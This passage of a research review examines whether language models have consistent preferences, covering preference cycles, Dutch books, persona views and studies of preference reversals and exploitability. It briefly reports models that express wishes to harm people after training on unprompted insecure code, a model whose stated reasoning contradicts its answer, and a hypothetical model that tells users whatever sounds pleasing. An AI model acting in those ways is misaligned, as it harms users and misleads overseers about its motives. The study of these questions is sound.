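Risk aversion of this kind also has an advantage over Thornley's other proposal and Barrington's during further training. The system satisfies all the axioms, so the threat of money pumps gives it no reason to change, and Forethought argues that such preferences would probably survive the system's own reflection. Ordinary training could still erode them. If developers reward a system for the highest average return over thousands of tasks, it may learn to be risk-neutral in those tasks, and could then become risk-neutral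 about its own resources too.

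## The case that language models have no single set of preferences

The arguments so far on both sides treat an AI system as one agent whose preferences either satisfy the axioms or don't. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a language model is not such an agent, because the way it produces text prevents its choices from being consistent with one another. Other writers locate the agent in a single conversation or in a character the model plays. On these views, a preference reversal may be a disagreement between two agents rather than an inconsistency in one.

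### Choosing the likeliest answer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next (strictly, to each token, which may be part of a word). In Goldstein's example, the text is "long explanations of AI are", and the model gives "dull" a probability of 0.4 and "fascinating" and "irrelevant" 0.3 each. The system then either picks the most likely word, which Goldstein calls greedy selection, or draws a word at random according to the probabilities. It adds that word to the text and repeats the process.

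An agent that maximizes expected utility compares how good its actions would be, but a language model choosing between two actions estimates which answer is more likely to follow the question. Goldstein argues that probability and expected value have different structures. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. But the expected value of a gamble between two prizes lies between the values of the prizes.

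Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities fit what sentences mean, so that if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether a claim is true, it gives "no" the same probability when asked whether the claim is untrue. The inconsistency arises when the system turns a spread of probabilities into one answer, not because the model misunderstands the questions.

### A cycle from a majority vote

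Suppose a model spreads its probability over four rankings of three actions:

| Ranking, best first | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

With greedy selection, the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Although each ranking is transitive, the totals form a cycle, as the votes did on Bales's company board. If the model will also pay a little for each exchange, a trader can lead it around the cycle as the dean led the candidate.

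The pattern is harder to see if the system draws its answers at random. Someone who asked the three questions once each, in separate sessions, would get this cycle about 22% of the time (0.6³) and the opposite cycle about 6% of the time (0.4³), or 28% in total. If every answer were a coin toss, they would get a cycle 25% of the time. Researchers therefore have to repeat each question many times to distinguish this pattern from coin tosses.

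Goldstein also claims that random drawing makes a cycle possible whenever a model gives some probability to any two rankings, but some pairs of rankings cannot produce one. Suppose the rankings are A, B, C and A, C, B. The model always chooses A over B and C, and only its choice between B and C varies, so its answers cannot form a cycle. The model can still lose money, because a trader can charge it for exchanging C for B in one session and B for C in another.

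With greedy selection, two rankings can never produce a cycle, because the more probable one decides every disagreement. A cycle requires at least three rankings that conflict in a particular way, none with a probability above one half. For example, there would be no cycle if a model gave probability 0.4 to A > B > C and 0.3 each to A > C > B and B > A > C, because it would prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each, and A to C with certainty. Goldstein concedes that the extent of the problem depends on whether a model's uncertainty is limited to rankings that mostly agree.

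### A sure loss from the likeliest prices

Goldstein's Dutch book has the same structure. Events A and B cannot both happen, and the model spreads its probability over three sets of estimates, each of them consistent:

| Probability of the estimates | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | 30% | 40% | 30% |
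| Weighted average | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The most likely answers for A and B come from the top row. But the answer for "A or B" is 30% in both of the other rows, so 30% has a total probability of 0.6 and is more likely than the top row's answer of 70%.

A casino now asks the model for the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100. The model answers in line with its likeliest estimates:

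1. It buys a bet on A for $30.
2. It buys a bet on B for $40.
3. It sells a bet on "A or B" for $30.

The model has paid $70 and received $30. If A or B happens, it collects $100 on one bet and owes $100 on the bet it sold. If neither happens, nobody owes anything. The model loses $40 either way.

The casino's question requires a single price for buying and selling. The same assumption weakened the simplest money pump for preference reversals. A model that could quote a lower price for buying than for selling might avoid the loss.

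The averages in the last row suggest another way to avoid the sure loss. As Goldstein notes, a person who was unsure which estimates were right would average them, and the averages are consistent (21% + 25% = 46%). A developer could do the same by having the system draw its answers at random, asking each question many times, and averaging the results. The sure loss in this example therefore comes from how the system selects one answer, and the same probabilities would give consistent prices if the developer averaged the answers instead.

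### Training and reasoning

Goldstein's examples show that some spreads of probability produce inconsistent choices. The word "never" in the title is justified only if real models will always have such spreads. Goldstein gives two reasons to expect them. The first is that human writing is varied, so a model that predicts it accurately must give some probability to many answers. The second is that training usually penalizes extreme predictions. Goldstein treats later training on human feedback as irrelevant, because the model still outputs probabilities afterward.

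But that training can change the probabilities a great deal. In the usual method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that gives each response a numerical score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that these scores can represent people's preferences only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. If there is a cycle, the scores impose an order anyway. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), this order matches the Borda count, a voting rule that in effect ranks options by their average success against all the others.

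If people's comparisons followed Goldstein's first table, each of the three actions would beat one rival 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, so all three would tie. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that, in practice, chance in training would probably give one action a slightly higher reward.

Developers then train the model to earn high rewards while staying close to its original behavior. Under the standard objective, if the reward for each action is the same in every comparison, the best policy satisfies

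odds of A over C after training = odds before training × e^((r(A) − r(C))/β)

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior. In Goldstein's example the odds of A over C start at 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. They rise above 1, which breaks the cycle, only if A's reward exceeds C's by more than about 0.4β. A small accidental difference might not be enough, but a developer who deliberately rewarded consistent choices could create a much larger one. The reward model might also score the same action differently when the question changes, and then the training would not impose a single order at all.

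Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect. If a model has just written that one sales lead is worth $280 and the other $200, and that it will recommend the more valuable lead, the most likely continuation is the name of the $280 lead. Picking the most likely answer then gives the same result as picking the one with the highest expected value. Goldstein accepts that near-certain probabilities would avoid the problem but doubts that training will produce them. That doubt is more plausible for matters of taste than for calculations with one right answer.

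The argument therefore seems to show only that predicting the next word does not guarantee consistency, not that it rules consistency out. *Revealed Rationality* cites earlier work in which researchers exploited language models with Dutch books and money pumps, but it also calls the violations "amenable to intervention".

### One scale with noise

A rival account gives the model a single scale of value and adds random error. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) assumes that a model reliably picks the better option when the difference in value is large enough, and may answer inconsistently when it is smaller. It puts this threshold at about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3, both older models, on its own scale of value. It relates these thresholds to a common formula for noisy choice:

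probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(v(A) − v(B))))

Here v is the value of each option, and a higher λ means less noise. With the λ of 6.7 estimated for GPT-4, the model picks the better option about 73% of the time when the values differ by 0.15.

This account predicts that the most frequent answers will not form a cycle. If the model usually picks A over B and B over C, then A has a higher value than B and B has a higher value than C, so the model will usually pick A over C. Asking the three questions enough times could therefore show whether a model fits this formula or Goldstein's table.

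Goldstein rejects describing a model's answers as noisy, because the token probabilities explain exactly why it gives them. But knowing how a model produces its answers doesn't settle which description predicts them best. A single preference scale with some error could still summarize those probabilities well, much as it could summarize a person's choices even if we understood their brain.

### The model and the conversation

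Goldstein's examples put each question to the model in a new session. Within one conversation, its earlier answers are part of the model's input. If it has already given A a 30% probability and B a 40% probability, a capable model can calculate that "A or B" is 70% likely. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which forms over a single conversation, and sees no reason in principle why the agent of the context can't be consistent.

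Such an agent might have different preferences in each conversation, depending on how it answered the opening questions. Goldstein compares it to a person who makes resolute choices. After picking A over B and B over C, it would stick with A over C, although the same model would pick C over A in a new session. Goldstein leaves open whether this agent really prefers A or is only following its earlier answers.

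The distinction affects how we should read the LessWrong post's results, because the author collected each choice and each price in a separate session. Suppose every session produces one of three agents with equal probability, and each agent values the two sales leads consistently:

| Agent | Value of the first lead | Value of the second lead | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 | $240 | First |
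| 2 | $150 | $140 | First |
| 3 | $100 | $300 | Second |

The first lead wins in two-thirds of the choice sessions. But a researcher who collects prices in separate sessions may compare one agent's price for the first lead with another agent's price for the second. The first lead has the higher price in only three of the nine equally likely pairs ($250 against $240 or $140, and $150 against $140). The model therefore appears to prefer the safer lead but put a higher price on the riskier one, although no agent has reversed its preferences. The post's lower bound also relies on randomly paired prices, so even that would be about 0.33 (2/3 − 1/3).

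This explanation works only if prices vary a lot between sessions. If a model always prices the first lead near $200 and the second near $300, but usually chooses the first, a fixed mixture of consistent agents cannot explain the reversal. A defender could reply that questions about prices produce different agents from questions about choices, which may be true but mostly restates the reversal.

Asking a model to choose between two options and price both in one conversation would directly test the agent that the conversation produces. Matching answers would show that this agent can be consistent, but not that the same model will give matching answers to two customers in separate conversations.

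### Playing a character

The idea that a conversation has its own agent is close to the role-play view. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character suggested by its instructions and the conversation so far. Many characters are possible at the start, and each exchange rules out some of them.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and keeps it in mind until the end, but a chatbot may just give answers that fit its previous ones, without ever picking an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. Similarly, when a model says it would sell a lead for $280, it may not have had a valuation before the question.

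Shanahan and colleagues argue that the underlying model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, although the characters it plays can appear to have them. On this view, we can ask whether a particular character's preferences are transitive, but it makes little sense to ask this about the model itself.

The same paper suggests regenerating a model's answer to test whether the model is making it up. The answers will vary widely if they are invented, but will change little if they are based on information stored in the model. Prices that stayed nearly the same over many sessions would count against the idea that the model invents them each time. A chatbot could also write down its object at the start of the game, and a purchasing system could record its valuations before trading.

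Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models, which developers have trained on text but not yet adjusted with human feedback. They say such feedback may blur the line between the model and its characters. They also warn that playing a role can have real effects, for example if the system can use email or a bank account.

### A character that lasts

Companies usually train models further before deploying them, and this training may give one character a lasting set of preferences. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) agree in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model can simulate many characters. They argue that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits and preferences then largely determine how the system behaves.

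Part of their evidence is that training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves elsewhere. A model trained to write insecure code without being asked may also express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This does not happen if the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what the training implies about the Assistant, since writing insecure code on request suggests obedience and doing so unprompted suggests malice. Such effects would be surprising if each conversation created a new agent from nothing.

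If the Assistant has preferences that carry over between conversations, researchers can reasonably compare its choices in one session with the prices it gives in another. How stable those preferences are is an empirical question. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant explains a system's behavior, and they report that emotional conversations can make a model drift from the Assistant character.

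They also describe contradictions within a single conversation, so even one conversation does not always contain one consistent agent. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They suspect that the model was trying to combine conflicting ideas about how the Assistant would answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the instability of models' answers may be the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. They offer two replies. One is that each session has its own agent. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied answers. A model with that goal might recommend the safer lead because the advice sounds prudent, and name a high price for the riskier one because the figure sounds impressive. Its behavior would then be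 consistent with its goal, but its answers would be a poor guide to what that goal was.

They add that coding agents now carry out long plans that are natural to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. However, the agents get their goals from users' instructions and start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

Philosophers disagree about what the agent is. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies it with the thread of a conversation rather than the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, favor the model as it runs in one conversation over both the abstract model and the thread, which can pass from one model to another. They argue that a model carries forward far more information than the written transcript contains. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, for example, it can draw on 64,000 separate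 internal links to earlier positions. But they also take seriously two views that identify the agent with a persona, and they argue that personas can be more coherent and repeatable than the role-play picture suggests.

Another possibility is that a model's internal probabilities might be consistent even if its stated ones conflict. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes rational internal states from rational behavior. Goldstein replies that such states would not guide action the way beliefs do. Either way, the owner of the small business would gain little from the model's internal consistency, because the model trades on the prices it states.

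### Many agents with one budget

Goldstein suggests that the exploitability of language models might help people keep AI systems in check. But a business that relies on a model can lose money through the same weakness, no matter what we count as the agent. If three employees each made one of the three trades in the simplest money pump for preference reversals, each could have consistent preferences, but their company would still lose $1.

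Separate sessions of a model can do the same if they share a budget. A business therefore has a reason to want consistency across sessions even if it accepts that each one is a different agent. It could try training the model to be consistent, or giving every session the same record of prices and past trades. If the sessions serve unrelated customers, differences between them may be harmless or even desirable, because the customers may want different things.

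## How often language models reverse their preferences between gambles

A business that wants its model to be consistent across sessions needs to know how inconsistent the model is now, and whether the inconsistencies are random or follow a pattern the business could correct for.

### Four models, choosing and pricing

The most direct evidence comes from the preregistered 2026 experiment behind the opening example of the two sales leads. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

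The author used 28 pairs of a P-bet and a D-bet. In some pairs the two bets had nearly the same expected value, and in others one bet had a modest advantage. Eight more pairs, in which one bet was clearly better, served as a check. Every pair appeared in three formats: probabilities as decimals, probabilities as fractions, and wording that treated the model as the owner of the bets. For each combination of model, setting, format and pair, the author requested ten choices, ten selling prices for the P-bet and ten for the D-bet, always in separate sessions. The total was 25,920 requests (4 models × 2 settings × 3 formats × 36 pairs × 30 answers).

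In the decimal format, the four models gave these results on average:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and prices disagree | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose P-bet, priced D-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose D-bet, priced P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound on disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

At both settings, about four-fifths of the disagreement was in the direction typical of people. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students made that reversal in 42.5% of their responses to imaginary bets and the opposite one in 3.1%, so the models at their lowest settings were about as inconsistent as people. The comparison is loose because each student gave both the choice and the prices.

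The models rarely contradicted themselves on the eight check pairs, so they could compare bets when the answer was clear. No model refused to answer, and only nine responses were unreadable. More reasoning reduced inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. Responses at the highest reasoning setting were also nearly ten times as long on average (452 tokens against 47). But Gemini became more consistent even though its visible answers got slightly shorter, so length does not fully explain the improvement.

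### Noise, ties and real reversals

Here c is the share of choices that go to the P-bet, and v is the probability that the P-bet gets the higher price. The rate of disagreement is c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v, where the first term is the rate of classic reversals and the second is the rate of opposite reversals. The rate of disagreement is at least |c − v|.

Pairing the answers in the most favorable way would therefore remove 14.2 points of the disagreement at the lowest reasoning settings (48.4 − 34.2) and 3.6 points at the highest. More reasoning cut this removable part by about three-quarters but the lower bound by only a fifth. It seems to have steadied the models' answers more than it aligned their choices with their prices.

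Chance inflates the lower bound somewhat. With only ten answers of each kind, a model that answered at random would have an average bound of about 0.16. But random answers would not favor either direction, whereas the models chose the P-bet more often than they priced it higher, by an average of 29.4 points at the lowest settings and 20.1 at the highest.

That gap could still arise without a real reversal. Suppose a model prices two sales leads at $280 each, their expected value, and always recommends calling the safer one first. This is consistent, since an agent that is indifferent between two leads may choose either. But the measure splits ties evenly, so v is 0.5 and c is 1. The rate of disagreement and the lower bound are then both 50%, and all of the disagreement is in the classic direction. The author counts prices within 25 cents of each other as tied, so this could happen in the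 pairs with nearly equal expected values.

Noisy pricing could have a similar effect, as it does in experiments on people. If a model always chooses the P-bet and prices it higher in 70% of draws, the reversal rate and the lower bound are both 30%, although its typical prices agree with its choices. A model clearly reverses its preference only if it usually chooses one bet and usually prices the other higher. The averages do not distinguish these cases, and the author lists better tests for random instability among the next steps.

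The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the models favored safer bets more when choosing than when pricing, but weaker evidence of how often they truly reversed a ranking.

The experiment also cannot show whether a model would contradict itself within one conversation, and it does not identify what causes the reversals. Models may focus more on probabilities when asked to choose and more on payoffs when asked for a price, as people seem to. Their preferences may instead be consistent within each session but differ between sessions. Or the models may have learned the pattern from descriptions of the classic experiments. All four developers have since released newer models, for which there seem to be no comparable results yet.

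### Do the choices agree with one another?

Models' choices conflict with their prices but mostly not with one another, which suggests that the models have some stable preferences.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All 12 favored a portfolio that had both a higher return and less risk than the alternative. In sets of three portfolios where two of the choices implied an order, the third choice fitted that order 86% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least 96% of the time for every other model.

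Older models gave similar results. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* found only 11 clear violations of transitivity in 600 statistical tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

However, a model can choose consistently between gambles and still reverse its preferences when it prices them, as people did in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, covered all four axioms:

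- Completeness: the researchers asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders. They counted a violation if the model changed its answer or said that it could not compare the options.
- Transitivity: the model compared three options in pairs. Some sets were about money and others about morality, such as whether to tell a lie that saves a life.
- Continuity: the model chose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100%, a consistent model should have switched from one option to the other only once.
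- Independence: the model chose between two gambles, then between mixtures of each with the same third gamble.

Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that did not. But the prompts for continuity and independence told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so they tested whether it could pursue a given goal rather than whether its own preferences were consistent. Some of the tests were also easy. In one independence question, both gambles had a 33% chance of paying $10, and otherwise one paid $30 and the other $20, so a model could answer correctly just by noticing that $30 is more than $20. The completeness test counted any refusal to rank two options as a failure, but Thornley and other critics of that axiom would dispute that such a refusal is irrational.

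Tak and colleagues also asked models for buying and selling prices for ordinary objects. People usually demand more for an object they own than they would pay to acquire it. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and other reasoning models gave higher buying prices than selling prices. This makes it less likely that ownership explains why models put high selling prices on D-bets, although bets may differ from ordinary objects here.

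Another difference between the two tasks is that models price bets one at a time but choose between them side by side. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* suggests that this can matter a great deal. Models in the study rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums, and their ratings were fitted with a curve in which the rating depends on the sum raised to a power. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano rated each sum in a separate session, the power was below about 0.2, so a win ten times as large got a rating at most 1.6 times as high. When they rated all the sums together, the power was between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings were close to proportional to the sums.

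However, this effect would work against the classic reversal, which involves overpricing the D-bet. If large prizes count for little when a model judges a bet on its own, the model should undervalue the D-bet, so judging bets one at a time cannot be the whole explanation. Asking for an answer in dollars probably matters too, as it seems to for people.

### The order and wording of the options

Much of the inconsistency within models' choices comes from details that should not matter. When Buchanan and Foster offered two identical portfolios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several other models almost always picked the same letter. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it can determine which option a model picks when they differ and the choice is close.

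To measure this, the researchers showed seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and inspect) each pair of portfolios in both orders. They counted how often a model picked the same position both times, which means that position decided the choice:

| Type of pair | Choices that position decided |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
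| The two are about equally good by the model's own standards | 42% |

The small business's two leads have equal expected value, so they could easily fall into the last group. If the owner always listed the newest lead first, a model with this bias might keep recommending new leads just because they came first. Asking again with the order swapped would reveal the bias.

Position bias also affects how we should read other experiments. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders before they tested transitivity, so a model that sees each pair in only one order may be less consistent than their scores suggest. Balancing the order of the bets, as in the reversal experiment, stops position from favoring either bet but does not remove its effect. For example, a model that always picked the first option would have a c of 0.5 whatever prices it gave.

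Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both original portfolios also changed how strongly models preferred one of those two over the other. The requirement to ignore such an option is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of gambles. The average score corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. Models usually kept the same order of preference, so the change mattered mainly when their original preference was weak.

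Rewording the question can change a model's apparent attitude to risk. The researchers estimated from Llama 3.1 8B's choices that the model treated an increase in standard deviation from 10% to 20% as equivalent to losing 2.7 percentage points of expected return. When they presented the same portfolios in a more compact format, the estimate fell to 0.05 points. The estimates for Gemma 4 31B varied much less, staying between 1.3 and 1.5 points for all three wordings. A developer who measured Llama's caution with one wording would learn very little about its behavior with another.

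### Reasoning models and expected value

Reasoning makes models less sensitive to such details, but the effect seems to depend on whether a developer trained the model to reason or a user asked it to.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected value. The models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with the imaginary agent's choices at 0.86 to 1, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers had selected gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

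Maximizing expected value is a stricter standard than consistency, as the square-root agent shows. But the reasoning models were also more consistent than the conversational models. The order of the options and whether outcomes were described as gains or losses hardly affected the reasoning models, but had large effects on the conversational ones.

The researchers then compared open-weight models that came in both conversational and reasoning versions, and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference. For example, the standard version of Qwen2.5-7B was in the conversational group, while its mathematical version was in the reasoning group.

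Asking an ordinary model to reason had less reliable effects. When Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence explanation, most conversational models moved closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, position bias became stronger in all of them. Llama 3.1 8B became more decisive in general, but its position bias grew about 15-fold while its response to expected returns grew only about fivefold.

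Even reasoning models' choices can depend on how the odds are presented. In some of their prompts, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and five of nothing. The most capable reasoning models changed only moderately, but conversational models and smaller reasoning models moved much further from expected value. The small business's data would look more like this list, since a sales system is more likely to contain a record of past leads than an exact probability for the next one.

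*The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, published in October 2026, includes choice data for several newer models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each chose a gamble over a sure amount in at least 94% of cases when the gamble had the higher expected value, and in at most 10% when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely (84% and 11%), and Llama 4 Maverick's choices barely depended on it (32% and 23%).

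These results are compatible with a reversal rate of 30.7% at the highest reasoning settings. A model that both chose and priced bets by expected value would have no real reversals. But neither Ge and colleagues nor the October study compared choices with prices, so a model could do well in both and still overprice D-bets. The reversal experiment also included many close comparisons. When a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value, most models in the October study took the sure amount. If models also favor the safer of two bets with the same expected value, some of the apparent reversals would be ties rather than real reversals.

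### Why larger models can look more human

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, seem to contradict the idea that models are becoming more rational. They gave 12 models 16 questions from psychology experiments, collecting 100 answers to each. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and larger or newer models usually answered these more rationally. The other six were about preferences, and there the larger or newer models gave more human answers:

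| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Claude 2, an older model, gave mostly human-like answers to only one of the preference questions.

The age of the models explains part of the conflict. The models Bini and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a later reasoning model. Their study therefore covers the growth of conversational models but not the effects of training models to reason. Their results also fit a finding by Ge and colleagues that larger models tend to be closer than smaller ones both to people and to expected value, since a small model that answers erratically resembles neither.

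How often models reverse their preferences also depends on the questions. One question presents two separate cases. In the first, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both cases offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first case and gamble in the second.

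All these options have an expected value of $1,500, so a model that follows expected value has no reason to prefer one. It could answer as people do merely because the wording breaks the tie. The study also defines a rational answer more narrowly than the axioms do. It requires the model to take the sure amount both times, but a model that gambled both times could be maximizing expected utility with a taste for risk.

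Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make larger models' preferences more human. Ge and colleagues found little support for this kind of explanation in the open-weight models they examined at successive stages of training. Neither training on preferred answers nor later reinforcement learning had a systematic effect. They suspect that earlier training on example responses accounts for most of the difference.

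When Bini and colleagues told the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility, the answers became only a little more rational. Adding further useful information to this instruction did not reduce the biases.

### Imitation and recognition

Models might reverse their preferences because they copy people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 copy human preferences. They told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth the same but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure sum in one currency and a lottery that paid ten units of one or the other. They took the sure sum more often when it was in the currency people preferred, though the effect weakened as the sum shrank.

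In a second study, the models favored the currency Tenits over the currency Tanas when the prompt included a report that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That report is not evidence of a preference for Tenits, because anyone who valued the two currencies equally would also want the larger sum.

The researchers also gave the models summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. One summary reported that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, another 1.31 times and a third 1.07 times. The models' own choices were more biased when the summary reported a stronger bias, even though the research described it as a bias. The prompt may partly explain this result, because it told the models to answer using only the information provided, and copying the summary may have been the best way to do that.

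These studies show that two older models imitate behavior described in a prompt, but not that models acquire their biases by imitating people in their training data, which would be harder to test. The October data count against the simplest version of that idea, in which models just copy the people they have read about. Psychologists have written a great deal about loss aversion and usually estimate that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, so copying should have produced higher weights than the 0.88 to 1.59 that *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* found.

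A model might also recognize a question from a textbook. Bini and colleagues used the original wording of well-known experiments, so the larger models they tested may have memorized more of the published results. This could explain why the same models gave rational answers about beliefs but humanlike answers about preferences. A textbook usually gives the correct answer to a probability puzzle, but for a choice between gambles it often reports what most people chose. Ge and colleagues reduced this risk by using gambles that were similar but not identical to the classic ones.

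At least some models treat such questions as tests. Tak and colleagues published Qwen3-8B's reasoning when it had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. The reasoning included repeated guesses about what the user was testing and concluded that "Indifferent" was the right answer because the model could not receive money, but the model then answered that it preferred the $30. Given this mismatch, a model's explanation may be a poor guide to why it chose as it did.

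One suggested follow-up is to repeat the reversal experiment with less familiar gambles. If most of the reversals occur because models recognize the classic pairs of bets, they should become rarer with bets that look different, and a business that asks a model about real sales leads might see few of them. If they occur because setting a price draws a model's attention to the payoffs, they should persist in any task where the model both chooses between options and puts a dollar value on them.

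## Whether inconsistent models lose money in trade and negotiation

A model that chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other could lose money if it had to trade at those prices. Researchers have used models' answers to calculate how much a trader could win from them. Experiments in which a model's decisions earn or lose something give stronger evidence of losses than these calculations do. Losses in a real business would be the strongest evidence, but they are hard to trace to inconsistent preferences, because a model can also lose money by believing a lie, bargaining badly or knowing less than the other side.

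### Profits calculated from a model's answers

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, for probabilities about a stock's return the next day. Each prompt showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, such as a return in either of the two middle ranges. They asked each question in a new session, as if the questions came from different users.

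In one case, the model gave probabilities of 40.00% for a small fall in the stock, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for either. The first two add up to 78.33%. Suppose a ticket on an event pays $1 if the event happens, and the model will buy or sell tickets at its stated probabilities. A trader buys from the model a third of a ticket on the small fall and a third on the small rise, and sells it a third of a ticket on either happening. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the trader keeps about 1.1 cents.

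With 14 events, a trader could combine bets in a great many ways. Andrews and Sarkar find the best combination with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to linear constraints:

guaranteed profit = the maximum over stakes b of [the minimum over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ)], where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The stake bᵢ is the number of tickets the trader buys, and is negative if the trader sells. Without the limit on total stakes, a trader could multiply any profit by betting more.

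The guaranteed profit per $1 staked also measures how far the answers are from being consistent. If it is 1 cent, adjusting the probabilities by at most one percentage point each would make the whole set consistent.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the most consistent answers, with an average profit of 0.21 cents per $1 staked. The profit reached 1 cent in 6 of the 100 cases. Mistral Small 3.2 had the least consistent answers, averaging 19.9 cents. The models differed much less in accuracy, but the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of 0.91). Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150% tomorrow would be perfectly consistent.

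Irrelevant details made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less consistent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The researchers added the same short note to all 14 questions. Inconsistency rose when the note mentioned that the person had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%. It rose most when the note described the person as optimistic about the stock, or as knowing little about forecasting but having a gut feeling of about 70%. Mentioning 70% may increase inconsistency by pulling every answer toward that number, including the answers for an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%.

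Relevant information did not always make the answers more consistent. A count of how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but a news headline about the company made them less consistent.

Random variation explains little of this. Averaging repeated answers would prevent the sure loss in Goldstein's example, but it helped GPT-OSS-120B only modestly, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. Its inconsistencies were mostly stable, so a trader could have found them once and exploited them repeatedly.

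But no one could trade with these models. Andrews and Sarkar describe the profits as a measure of inconsistency, not as financial returns.

### Different wording, different prices

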